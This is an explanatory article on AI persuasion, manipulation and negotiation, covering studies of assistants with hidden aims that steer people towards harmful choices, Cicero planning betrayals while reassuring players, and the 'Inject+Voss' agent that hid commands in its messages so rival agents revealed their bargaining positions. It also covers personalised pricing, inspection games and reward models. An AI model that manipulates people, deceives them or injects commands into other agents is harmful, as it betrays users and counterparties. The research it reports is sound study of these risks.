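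Prediction helped more when the researchers used it to choose replies without the extra personal data. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a person's opinion would change, given the conversation so far. Before each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points for open models and about 0.6 for leading commercial ones. It raised a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, matching one version of the much larger GPT-4o. The predictor's input included what people had written, so the chosen replies may have been somewhat adapted to them.

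The most effective of eight strategies was to provide a lot of facts and evidence. Chatbots told to do this moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which presents an argument in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive.

The models' factual claims were often wrong. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The errors may be a side effect of making so many claims, because telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

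### Beating expert humans

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the University of Oxford have since tested newer models against skilled human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The best performers could win £1,000. The table shows how far each group shifted people's views on political issues, compared with a non-political chat.

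| Persuader | Average effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems (first two experiments) | 13.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They still lost by 4.1 points. But when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, its lead disappeared. Without the limits, it wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half.

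The limits cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. Thirteen averages can't prove that the claims caused the difference, but the speed limit was an experimental change, and it made the AI less persuasive, as this explanation predicts.

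Knowing the listener may also matter less when a persuader has many arguments. Suppose there are ten arguments for a policy and each person finds only one of them convincing. A persuader who has time for only one argument and picks it at random convinces 10% of people. If personal data triples the chance of picking the right one, the persuader convinces 30%. But a persuader who presents all ten convinces everyone without any data. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this as one possible reason why more claims persuade more people. Other possibilities are that each claim adds a little, or that people take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

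The AI also had an advantage in a further experiment with real money, where people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity for seven years increased donations by about 7 pence per person, while the AI increased them by 21 pence. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) also reports that language models did better than people at donation appeals, across different levels of personalisation.

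Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and people who aren't being paid may not argue with a chatbot about policy for that long.

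### Why the results on personalisation differ

The two large sets of results conflict less than they appear to. Salvi and colleagues' interval includes effects as small as the one in the much larger British study. They also told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, which left it less room to make many arguments, so choosing the right one may have mattered more. Nobody has tested this directly, but an experiment could, by varying both message length and personal data.

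Studies of single messages also disagree. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven small studies with 1,788 people in total. Messages that ChatGPT had matched to the reader's psychological profile were significantly more influential than messages without personalisation. But *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes an experiment by Hackenburg and Helen Margetts in which GPT-4 used up to nine personal attributes to tailor political messages. On average, the tailored messages were no more persuasive than a well-written generic one.

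The kind of personalisation differed, and the quality of the message it was compared with may have differed too. It is easier to improve on a bland message than on a good one, so a fair test of personalisation has to compare the tailored message with the best single message, as in the tram example.

Results also depend on which outcome researchers measure. People may like a tailored message, or rate it as persuasive, without changing their minds. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on whether they gave to charity.

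These results don't rule out a large effect from personal data. The British chatbots had at most a person's opinion, their reasons and nine facts about them, while some companies have years of messages, searches and purchases. Language models also predict individuals poorly from demographics alone, so richer records could improve targeting. But even perfect predictions would add little where the same arguments persuade nearly everyone.

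A chatbot can also learn about people by asking what they think during a conversation, so it has less need for information collected beforehand. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. Some of that gain may come from answering each person's objections, but longer exposure and more claims could also explain it.

### Assistants with hidden aims

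So far the persuaders have mostly argued for a political opinion or a charity. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested assistants that tried to get people to make bad decisions. Its 233 participants considered imaginary financial choices, such as what to buy, or emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an assistant.

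Some people talked to a neutral assistant that tried to help them. Others talked to one with a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and a third group talked to one that had the same aim and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option.

| Decisions | Neutral assistant | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
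| Emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

(The financial figures come from the paper's results section. Its abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the one with a hidden aim.)

Adding the list of tactics made no difference to how often people switched, so the hidden aim alone was enough to influence their choices. In the trust game, likewise, two adversaries with the same predictions treated people very differently because the researchers had given them different goals. Most people still found the manipulative assistants helpful. In the financial scenarios, 13% of those who used the assistant with only a hidden aim mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 29% of those who used the one with tactics.

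The effects are large, but the choices were hypothetical, and people had little information beyond what the assistant told them. A person about to spend their own money might check another source. Each combination of assistant and decision type also had only about 39 participants. The experiment didn't vary how much the assistants knew about people, so it can't show whether personal data would have made them more persuasive.

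In a much larger Google DeepMind evaluation, Akbulut and colleagues tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model in conversations about public policy, investments and food supplements in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The model had a hidden goal in every conversation, such as getting the person to favour a risky fund. The researchers told one version to use manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, and told another to pursue the same goal without deceiving people or inventing misinformation. A comparison group read one-sided information cards.

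In the policy conversations, the instruction to manipulate raised the share of replies containing a manipulative cue from 8.8% to 30.3%. Both versions changed opinions more than the cards did, but the version instructed to manipulate was not significantly more effective than the other.

The results varied by subject and country, so a company that tested a model only on British investors would learn little about its effect on Indian patients. When people already leaned towards the option the model was promoting, instructing it to manipulate them made it better at strengthening their view about investments. In the health conversations, the model without that instruction was worse than the cards at strengthening people's preferences. Results in India differed significantly from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons.

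The evaluation can't separate the effect of manipulation from that of ordinary persuasion, because people who changed their minds had usually heard some of both.

### Predicting who will follow a recommendation

Researchers at the Technion, an Israeli university, have studied the problem of predicting whether a person will be persuaded, using a game in which an expert recommends hotels.

In each round, the expert sees seven real reviews of a hotel and their scores. The expert sends the text of one review to the player. The player can't see any scores and must decide whether to go to the hotel or stay at home. The expert gains whenever the player goes, while the player wants to go only if the hotel is good. Both then see the result and move on to another hotel.

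Suppose a hotel's review scores are 9.8, 9.2, 8.5, 7.9, 7.1, 6.4 and 5.0. Their average is 7.7, so the hotel is bad in the version of the game where a good hotel averages at least 8. A greedy expert always sends the highest-scoring review, here the 9.8. An honest expert sends the best review of a good hotel and the worst review of a bad one. Players have to reason about the expert as well as read the review, because a glowing review is weak evidence if the expert sends one for every hotel.

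*Predicting Decisions in Language Based Persuasion Games* (Apel, Erev and colleagues, 2020) paired people as experts and players for ten rounds, in which the players chose between a hotel and staying at home. The best model predicted 78.8% of the players' decisions correctly. Always guessing "hotel" would have been right 73.3% of the time. The model did better because it recognised some of the occasions when players stayed at home.

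That model used only the text of the reviews. When the researchers added the player's earlier decisions, its accuracy fell to 76.9%. Some other models improved slightly with this information, so a player's history may still help. But in this game, the text a player was about to read was more useful for prediction than their earlier decisions.

*Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2023) then tested whether predictions would still work with unfamiliar experts. The researchers turned the game into a phone app and collected 87,204 decisions by 245 players. They trained their models on players who had met six automatic experts, and tested the models on other players who had met six different ones.

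One of the best models predicted 82.6% of decisions correctly. Adding simulated players to its training data raised this to 83.6%. These players sometimes trusted the expert, sometimes judged the text and sometimes guessed, but became more likely to make the right decision with experience.

The small overall gain came from the hard cases, about 15% of the total, where differently initialised copies of the model gave different predictions. Accuracy there rose from 53.7% to 60.8%. The high average accuracy therefore comes mostly from decisions that are easy to predict. A persuader has most to gain from undecided people, and predictions for them were only moderately better than chance.

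An expert can use such predictions to choose what to send. *Designing an Automatic Agent for Repeated Language based Persuasion Games* (Raifer, Rotman and colleagues, 2021) describes an automated expert that predicts the player's next decision and its own future earnings for each possible review. It considers future earnings because misleading someone now can reduce later sales. Suppose a glowing review of a bad hotel has an 80% chance of making a sale now but lowers the chance in the next round to 40%, while a lukewarm review has a 60% chance now and leaves a 70% chance in the next round. Over the two rounds, the glowing review brings in 1.2 sales on average and the lukewarm one 1.3. The researchers report that their expert did better than strong alternatives and adapted to different players.

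The language models that people chat with may not be the best at predicting how people respond to persuasion. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared models before and after the training that turns them into helpful assistants. In a persuasion game with a seller and a buyer, the models without assistant training predicted people's choices more accurately in 32 of 36 comparisons. The researchers suggest that assistant training teaches a model to expect behaviour that people approve of, whereas real players also bluff and retaliate. The assistant-trained models did better on gambles and one-shot games, where players have no earlier moves to react to. A company could therefore use one model to predict people and another to talk to them.

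### What European law forbids

The EU's AI Act is one of the few laws aimed directly at manipulative AI. Article 5 bans a range of practices, two of which concern manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities:

- using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made
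- exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, in order to distort their behaviour or with that effect

Both bans cover only systems that materially distort behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

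Neither ban depends on whether the system personalises its approach or how well it predicts people. That fits the evidence, since a system can do harm by using the same approach on everyone. The law also covers distortion that nobody intended, because it refers to a system's effect as well as its objective.

Proving harm is the hard part, because the ban on manipulative techniques depends on whether the technique changed a person's decision, and nobody can observe that treatment effect for one person. In Sabour and colleagues' financial scenarios, 61.4% of decisions shifted to a harmful option with the hidden-aim assistant and 28.3% with the neutral one. If the hidden aim never protected anyone from a bad choice, it caused 33.1 of every 61.4 harmful shifts, or 54%. With the figures in the paper's abstract, the share is 43%. Even with such a large effect, the odds that any particular victim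 would have made the same mistake anyway are close to even.

When the effect is smaller, it is almost impossible to tell whether a chatbot changed a particular person's choice. If a chatbot raises the share of people who buy a bad product from 10% to 11%, only one buyer in 11 bought it because of the chatbot. Among a million users, though, 10,000 more people would buy the product.

The words "reasonably likely" help regulators because they can show what a system does to a group instead of identifying a victim. A randomised experiment is the natural way to show this, but it can't ethically expose people to significant harm, so Akbulut and colleagues used small stakes, such as a bonus of a few pounds. A regulator would have to infer large losses in real life from small ones in an experiment, which is risky because results differ between topics and countries.

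The list of vulnerabilities also has gaps. In Sabour and colleagues' financial scenarios, people with lower self-esteem were more likely to switch to harmful options. Low self-esteem is not a disability or a social or economic situation, so a company that targeted it might fall outside the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities. A regulator would then have to show that the company had used manipulative or deceptive techniques.

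## What does a negotiator gain by predicting the other side?

Unlike a persuader, who tries to change what someone wants, a negotiator can profit just by finding out the worst terms the other side would accept.

Economists study this with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, offers the other a share of 10 units of money. The other player, the responder, can accept the offer or refuse it, and after a refusal both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept anything above zero, but in experiments many people refuse offers that they consider unfair. Suppose the responders' lowest acceptable offers are spread like this:

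| Offer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share for whom this is the minimum | 20% | 20% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Share who would accept it | 20% | 40% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Proposer's average earnings | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.0 |

A proposer who knows only this distribution does best by offering 4 to everyone. The proposer then earns 5.4 on average and responders get 3.6. The remaining unit is lost because 10% of responders refuse.

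A proposer who knows each person's minimum can offer exactly that. Nobody refuses, the proposer earns 7.2, and responders' average falls to 2.8. Of the proposer's extra 1.8 units, 1.0 comes from ending refusals and 0.8 from responders' earnings. The most easy-going responders lose the most. Someone who would settle for 1 now gets 1 instead of 4, while someone who insists on 5 gets 5 instead of nothing.

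Real predictions are less accurate. Suppose the proposer's estimate of each minimum is right half the time, one unit too low a quarter of the time, and one unit too high the rest of the time.

| What the proposer does | Refusals | Proposer's average | Responders' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| offers 4 to everyone | 10% | 5.40 | 3.60 |
| offers each person's estimated minimum | 25% | 5.15 | 2.35 |
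| offers one unit more than the estimate | 0% | 6.20 | 3.80 |
| makes the most profitable offer given both the estimate and the distribution | 2.5% | 6.40 | 3.35 |
| knows each minimum exactly | 0% | 7.20 | 2.80 |

If the proposer adds a safety margin to the rough estimate, both sides do better than if the proposer ignores it, but if the proposer trusts it completely, both do worse. The proposer earns the most with a slightly more aggressive offer than the one that benefits both, and this leaves responders worse off again.

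### Planning around what people will do

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private, write down their moves in secret and reveal them all at once. Players need allies to get far, but their promises aren't binding. Cicero, a program that Meta announced in 2022, was the first to play the full game at a human level. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

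Before each message, Cicero went through roughly these steps:

1. It predicted every player's next move from the board and the conversation so far.
2. It looked for a good move of its own against those predictions.
3. It chose a move to suggest to the player it was talking to, one that would help Cicero and that the player might plausibly agree to.
4. A language model wrote a message that fitted both moves, and filters discarded messages that made no sense or gave too much away.

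Step 1 is harder than it sounds. A network trained to imitate people learns their habits but, as *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) points out, it often plays worse than the people it imitates. A program that calculates the best move plays well, but it may expect moves that no human would make. The solution was to combine the two in a method called piKL, which picks the plan π that maximises

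(expected value of π) − λ · Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/τ(a)).

Here τ(a) is the probability that the imitation network gives to move a, and π(a) is the probability that the plan gives it. The sum, known as the KL divergence, measures how far the plan departs from human play, and λ sets the penalty for departing. The best plan gives each move a probability proportional to

τ(a) · e^(Q(a)/λ),

where Q(a) is the move's expected value. Suppose people in some position support their ally 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time, and attacking is worth 0.1 more. With λ = 1, the program attacks 22% of the time, almost like a person. With λ = 0.1 it attacks 40% of the time, and with λ = 0.001 practically always.

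*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) tested this in a version of Diplomacy without messages. With λ = 0.1, the program predicted human moves as accurately as the imitation network and played much better. With λ = 0.001, it played at least as well as programs that didn't account for human habits, and its moves were still far closer to people's than theirs were. A program can therefore use a large λ to predict other players and a small one to choose its own moves.

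Cicero also planned well and wrote fluent messages, so it is unclear from its score how much prediction helped. Meta had tried to make it honest because players who lie lose allies, but Peter Park and colleagues later found games in which it planned to betray players while reassuring them.

### Winning without a model of the opponent

The strongest poker programs won without trying to exploit individual opponents' habits. In 2017, Libratus beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It had learned by playing against itself until its strategy was close to equilibrium. It analyzed the professionals' play overnight only to find which of their bet sizes it lacked a good answer to, and then worked out better answers. Two years later its successor, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player tables with a strategy also learned from self-play.

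A poker player who follows the equilibrium can win money without knowing anything about the opponent, because poker offers many ways to go wrong, such as calling a large bet with a hopeless hand. Matching pennies is unusual in that heads and tails do equally well against a fair coin, so a player who follows the equilibrium breaks even against everybody.

Negotiators can't rely on equilibrium play in the same way. If responders cared only about money, the equilibrium of the ultimatum game would be to offer the smallest possible amount. A proposer who offered 1 to the people in the example would earn 1.8 on average, a third of what offering 4 earns. And while one player's loss in two-player poker is the other's gain, negotiators who fail to agree can both lose. A negotiator therefore needs some model of people, but it need not be detailed. Just knowing how their responses are distributed raises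 the proposer's average earnings from 1.8 to 5.4, and perfect knowledge of each individual adds only another 1.8.

### Language models at the bargaining table

Companies already let software bargain for them. Walmart, for example, has used an automated system to renegotiate supplier contracts since 2022. To find out what makes such agents effective, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues ran a competition from MIT in which 253 people wrote instructions for a negotiating agent (*Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025). All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and each bargained with every other over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer.

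The published study covers more than 180,000 negotiations, according to Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. Agents told to be friendly and sympathetic reached more deals but got less out of each one. Dominant agents got more from the deals they reached but, Walsh reports, were more likely to end in deadlock. The proposer in the ultimatum game faces the same trade-off when choosing between a low offer and a safe one.

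Two entries tried to learn about the other side in very different ways. One, the overall winner, wrote an analysis before bargaining, including what its counterpart probably wanted and knew. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations, and it ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for the impression it left on its counterparts. Its instructions also required it to rank its goals, set price limits and keep its reasoning hidden. Nobody tested these parts separately, so the analysis of the counterpart may explain only part of its success.

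The entry that claimed the most value, "Inject+Voss", hid commands in its messages that got the other agent to reveal its bargaining position, so it didn't need to predict anything. It then held out for terms as good as those the agent had revealed. This put it in nearly the same position as a proposer who knows everyone's minimum. The other agents rated it among the worst 4% to deal with. Hidden commands would not work the same way on a person.

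Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining*, compared people and language models with Bayesian agents, which explicitly modelled the other players and revised their probabilities as they saw what others did. Players traded chips that they valued differently. In the 2025 version of the paper, groups of Bayesian agents achieved 74–80% of the greatest possible total gain, compared with 54–69% for people and GPT-4o and 42–45% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. The Bayesian agents made aggressive proposals that others often rejected. They also calculated offers more precisely than a person can, so their lead may not come from the modelling alone.

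A small experiment isolates the value of prediction better. In Ali (2026), *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, the language model Qwen3-Next-80B played the representatives of three groups. One representative chose a plan to put to a vote, and a single "no" sent every group back to its fallback payoff. Two copies of the proposer separately played each of 60 games. Both saw the same payoffs, but one also saw how many groups would gain from each plan. The copies with this count reached agreements that benefited every group in 31 games, compared with six for the copies without it.

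The voters were very easy to predict. They approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and whenever a group would have lost points under an offer, its representative voted no. Two of the four plans benefited everyone, so a proposer who picked at random would have succeeded in about 30 games. The model did far worse than chance when it had to work out the votes itself, and only about as well when it could see who would gain.

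Newer models can outperform people in some negotiations. In a sale negotiation in *PieArena* (2026), people got 39.7% of the surplus, which is the gap between the most a buyer would pay and the least a seller would accept, and the language model got the other 60.3%. In a hiring negotiation, people got 53.8%, but with only 40 sessions that was not significantly different from half. Two scenarios are too few to show how models do against people in general, and the shares don't show whether the model did better in the sale by predicting what its opponent would do or by bargaining harder.

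Comparisons between models suggest that bargaining harder matters a good deal. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3, when selling, opened at three times its cost, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. o3 got a high share of the surplus and closed a high share of its deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which conceded fastest as a buyer, got only 24.3% of the surplus. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded slowly as a seller and got 72.6%, but it had the lowest deal rate of any seller (still 91.7%).

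However, models don't always press an advantage. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) varied how much each side lost by waiting. In one condition, each round of delay cost the buyer 60% of a deal's value and the seller 10%. In theory, the buyer should then get about 13% of the surplus, but it got 40.2%. When the researchers reversed the positions, the buyer got 70.9%, compared with about 90% in theory. Agents in both conditions settled closer to an equal split than theory predicts, which benefited the weaker side.

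### Prices for one person

Most shops don't haggle, so a price tag is an ultimatum offer that the customer can take or leave. A seller who could use personal data to estimate the most each customer will pay would be in the position of the informed proposer. Economists call setting prices this way personalised pricing, and its critics call it surveillance pricing.

In the best experiment on personalised prices, published in 2023, Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra tested them at a recruitment website. They estimated that personalised prices would raise profits by 19% compared with the best single price. More than 60% of customers would pay less, but those who paid more would lose more than the others gained. The customers were firms looking for staff, so shoppers may respond differently.

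There is much less evidence of what shops do. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began questioning companies that claim to help sellers set targeted prices. In January 2025, FTC staff reported that retailers can track and use details as small as mouse movements and items left in an online basket. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said that retailers "frequently" used personal information to tailor prices. But the staff's initial analysis relied on documents from intermediaries such as Mastercard and Accenture, and those documents are better evidence of what the tools can do than of what any shopper paid.

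By August 2026, the FTC was more cautious. Its *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) says that the extent of the practice "is not well understood" and that its effects on consumers are unclear. In October, the FTC ordered nine companies, including Delta, Uber, Walmart and Instacart, to explain how they set prices. *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the inquiry also covers gig workers, including whether companies use personal data to find the lowest pay each worker will accept.

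Several of the companies deny setting prices this way. Durbin (2026), in *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal data*, quotes Delta as saying that it has never used, tested or planned individual offers based on personal data. Walmart's chief executive has ruled out using income, shopping history or willingness to pay. Target says only that it doesn't use personal information to *raise* prices. A shop that sets a high price for everyone and sends personal discounts to customers who would otherwise leave could truthfully say the same.

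Most public cases of surveillance pricing involve location. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, mentions that Target paid $5 million in 2022 to settle a lawsuit accusing it of showing customers different prices in its car parks than in its shops. A San Francisco reporter found that booking sites quoted less for the same New York hotel rooms when the browser appeared to be in Phoenix. The most personal example is a whistleblower's allegation, cited by New York's city council, that a ride-hailing app charged people more when their phone batteries were low. These cases are weak evidence that companies widely estimate what each individual will pay, but the lack of stronger cases is also weak evidence that they don't, since a shopper sees only one price. To settle the question, an outside investigator would have to request the same product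 at the same moment with profiles that differ only in their personal data.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers have begun to regulate personalised pricing before better evidence is available. Since 2022, EU law has required online sellers to tell consumers when an automated decision has personalised a price. New York State has a similar rule, and from July 2027 Connecticut will require the sentence "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", according to InfoLawGroup's *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone*.

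The FTC's proposal calls for more than a single sentence of disclosure. Where customers reasonably assume that everyone sees the same price, a seller should disclose that the price is personal, what it is based on and which kinds of data went into it. Telling customers that their price is "specially selected" would probably be misleading. The agency's examples include a hotel that charges more after working out that a guest is travelling to a funeral, and a ride-hailing company that charges more because a customer has no rival apps installed. The ride-hailing company has learned how few alternatives the customer has, which is what any negotiator would most like to know.

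The proposal is limited because the FTC has no power to ban personalised pricing outright, the statement is not binding, and the agency takes no position on whether some practices would be unfair even with full disclosure.

Some places have gone further and passed bans. Smalley lists New Jersey, Connecticut, Maryland and Seattle. New York's city council approved a ban by 44 votes to 5 in November 2026, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation. The New York ban exempts genuine and transparent discounts and loyalty schemes. This exemption is popular with shoppers, but it leaves regulators to decide when a personal discount is really a surcharge on everybody else.

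### How the weaker side can respond

Disclosure helps customers only if they can act on it. The FTC suggests private browsing, a virtual private network (which hides a user's location), or a shop that charges everyone the same prices. The first two withhold information from the seller. Withholding information from the proposer in the ultimatum game would raise responders' average from 2.8 to 3.6.

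Keeping information private protects people less when others have a reason to reveal theirs. Suppose half of a shop's customers would pay up to 10 for something that costs the shop nothing, and the other half up to 6. The best single price is 6, because charging 10 would lose half the customers. If the second group can prove they can't pay more, with a student card for instance, the shop can charge them 6 and everyone else 10. The first group now pays 4 more per person, though they have revealed nothing about themselves.

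Committing in advance is a bolder reply, and it turns the predictor's skill against it. A responder who is certain to refuse anything below 7 will get 7 from a proposer who can predict this, because keeping 3 is better than keeping nothing. The same stubbornness earns nothing from a proposer who offers 4 to everyone. People can also refuse in order to mislead a proposer who learns from their behaviour. Someone who would really accept 2 loses 2 units by refusing it, but if the proposer then starts offering 4, a single later round makes up the loss. (Shoppers who leave goods in an online basket and wait for a discount code are trying something similar.)

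Comparing offers takes less nerve. If a rival sells the same product for 7, a shop can't charge 10 to a customer who checks, however much data it has. But competition doesn't always protect customers. The FTC cites theoretical work by Andrew Rhodes and Jidong Zhou, who found that consumers can be worse off when only some firms can personalise prices than when all or none can.

An AI agent could do the comparing and haggling, but its quality affects the price. In experiments described in Stanford HAI's *The art of the automated negotiation*, buyers whose agent was weaker than the seller's paid around 2% more than they would have with an equally good one. On a $1,000 phone that is $20, which many people would pay to avoid haggling. An agent can also make mistakes that its user wouldn't. One agent paid $900 for an iPhone when its user wanted to spend $500.

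An agent that has been told its user's highest price can also reveal it, as the victims of Inject+Voss did in the MIT competition. A user can reduce this risk by giving the agent a lower limit than the real one, but this means missing some acceptable deals. A cap in the payment system would be a better safeguard against overspending than an instruction to the agent, because it would apply no matter what the agent had agreed to.

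## What does predictability cost people who check the work of AI systems?

Someone who hands shopping or programming to an AI agent has to decide how much of its work to check. Checking everything would take too long, so most of the work goes unchecked. A party that can predict which items the checker will look at knows where a mistake or violation will go unnoticed. If it can predict the checker's judgments, it knows which mistakes or violations will get through even when they are checked.

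### The inspection game

Game theorists study the choice of what to check with the inspection game. One party can follow a rule or break it, and an inspector can check or not. Suppose an undetected violation gains 1 and a detected one costs 4. If the inspector checks a random share c of items, a violation is worth on average

(1 − c) − 4c = 1 − 5c.

At a checking rate of 20%, violating is worth nothing, and at any higher rate it loses money.

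Suppose the inspector still checks 20% of items on average, but the inspected party can tell which half have a 5% chance of being checked and which half have a 35% chance. A violation gains 0.75 on average for each item in the first half and loses 0.75 for each item in the second, so a violator who sticks to the first half profits even though the inspector does as much checking as before.

Inspectors who choose by hand can easily create such differences, because people who try to be random avoid repeating themselves. An inspector who checks 20% of items on average but never two in a row checks none of the items that come right after a check and 25% of the rest. A violator is therefore safe on the item after each check.

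*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) gives the standard result that the inspection game's only equilibrium is mixed: the inspector sometimes checks, and the inspected party sometimes violates. If nobody violated, the inspector would stop checking to save effort, and violating would then be worthwhile.

Fixed quotas cause another problem, because the other party can count the visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) builds on a game by Dresher in which an inspector spreads a limited number of visits over a longer period. Suppose the inspector has one visit for two days and the other party can violate once. If the inspector comes on the first day, the second day will be uninspected; otherwise, the visit is certain to come on the second day. The inspector does best to come on the first day with probability one sixth. Violating on the first day is then worth 1 − 5/6 = 1/6, and waiting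 for an uninspected second day is also worth 1/6.

An inspector who tossed a coin each morning to decide whether to visit would also make one visit on average, but a violation on either day would lose 1.5. The quota is weaker because knowing whether the inspector has visited helps people predict later visits.

Inspectors can announce the odds of an inspection, but they have to hide the outcome of each random draw. According to *Recursive Inspection Games*, an inspector who can commit to the equilibrium probabilities keeps the other party acting legally as long as inspections remain.

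### Letting a computer choose

*Inspection games* (2002), by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, traces this theory to arms control in the 1960s and surveys its later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring. Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used it since August 2007. Pita, Jain and colleagues describe their program, ARMOR, in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (2009). ARMOR randomises checkpoints on the roads into the airport and the routes of dog patrols in the terminals. The US Federal Air Marshal Service has tried a similar program to schedule marshals on international flights.

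ARMOR treats security as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other observes it before acting, as an attacker might watch an airport for weeks. The best strategy rarely guards every target equally often. Suppose an attack would do 2 units of damage at one terminal and 1 at another, and the police can fully protect only one at a time. If they guard each half the time, an attacker can expect to do 1 unit of damage at the first terminal. If they guard the first terminal two-thirds of the time, the attacker can expect to do only two-thirds of a unit at either. A real airport has far more targets and routes, and the police don't know what kind of attacker they face, so they need software to find the right odds.

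Officers can override ARMOR's schedule when local conditions require it. That is sensible, but if they always override it for the same reasons, part of the schedule would become predictable again.

It is hard to say how much the program has improved safety. Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues proposed a framework for evaluating such systems and applied it to ARMOR. They warn that the tests computer scientists normally use, such as proofs that a schedule is optimal, may be largely irrelevant. Attacks on any one airport are also too rare for a before-and-after count to show an effect. The case for computed randomisation therefore rests mostly on theory.

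### Predicting what raters will like

Random selection hides which items a checker will look at, but the checker's judgement may still be predictable. Companies that train language models build predictors of such judgements.

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies and say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score r, so that the probability of a rater preferring reply A to reply B is

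1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

This is the quantal response formula with η equal to 1. If one reply scores one point higher than another, 73% of raters should prefer it. Engineers fit the scores by minimising log loss on the recorded comparisons, then train the language model to write replies that score well.

A reward model is therefore a learner model, like the stand-in players that Dezfouli and colleagues used to train their adversaries. The companies want a helpful assistant, but they train it against a prediction of what people will approve.

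*DualEval* (2026) reports how often two reward models picked the reply that a person preferred. It left out ties, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Subject | Comparisons | Proprietary reward model | Public reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Generic | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |

Raters disagree so much that no predictor can get a perfect score. In *TASTE* (2026), where panels of five designers compared AI-generated graphics, the average designer agreed with the panel's majority 74% of the time. People are also inconsistent in their own choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same reply in 68% of them. A predictor can still be more accurate than a person is consistent, as with simulated survey answers.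 These tasks differ too much to set a ceiling for the scores in the table, but the results suggest that a predictor scoring in the seventies may have little room to improve.

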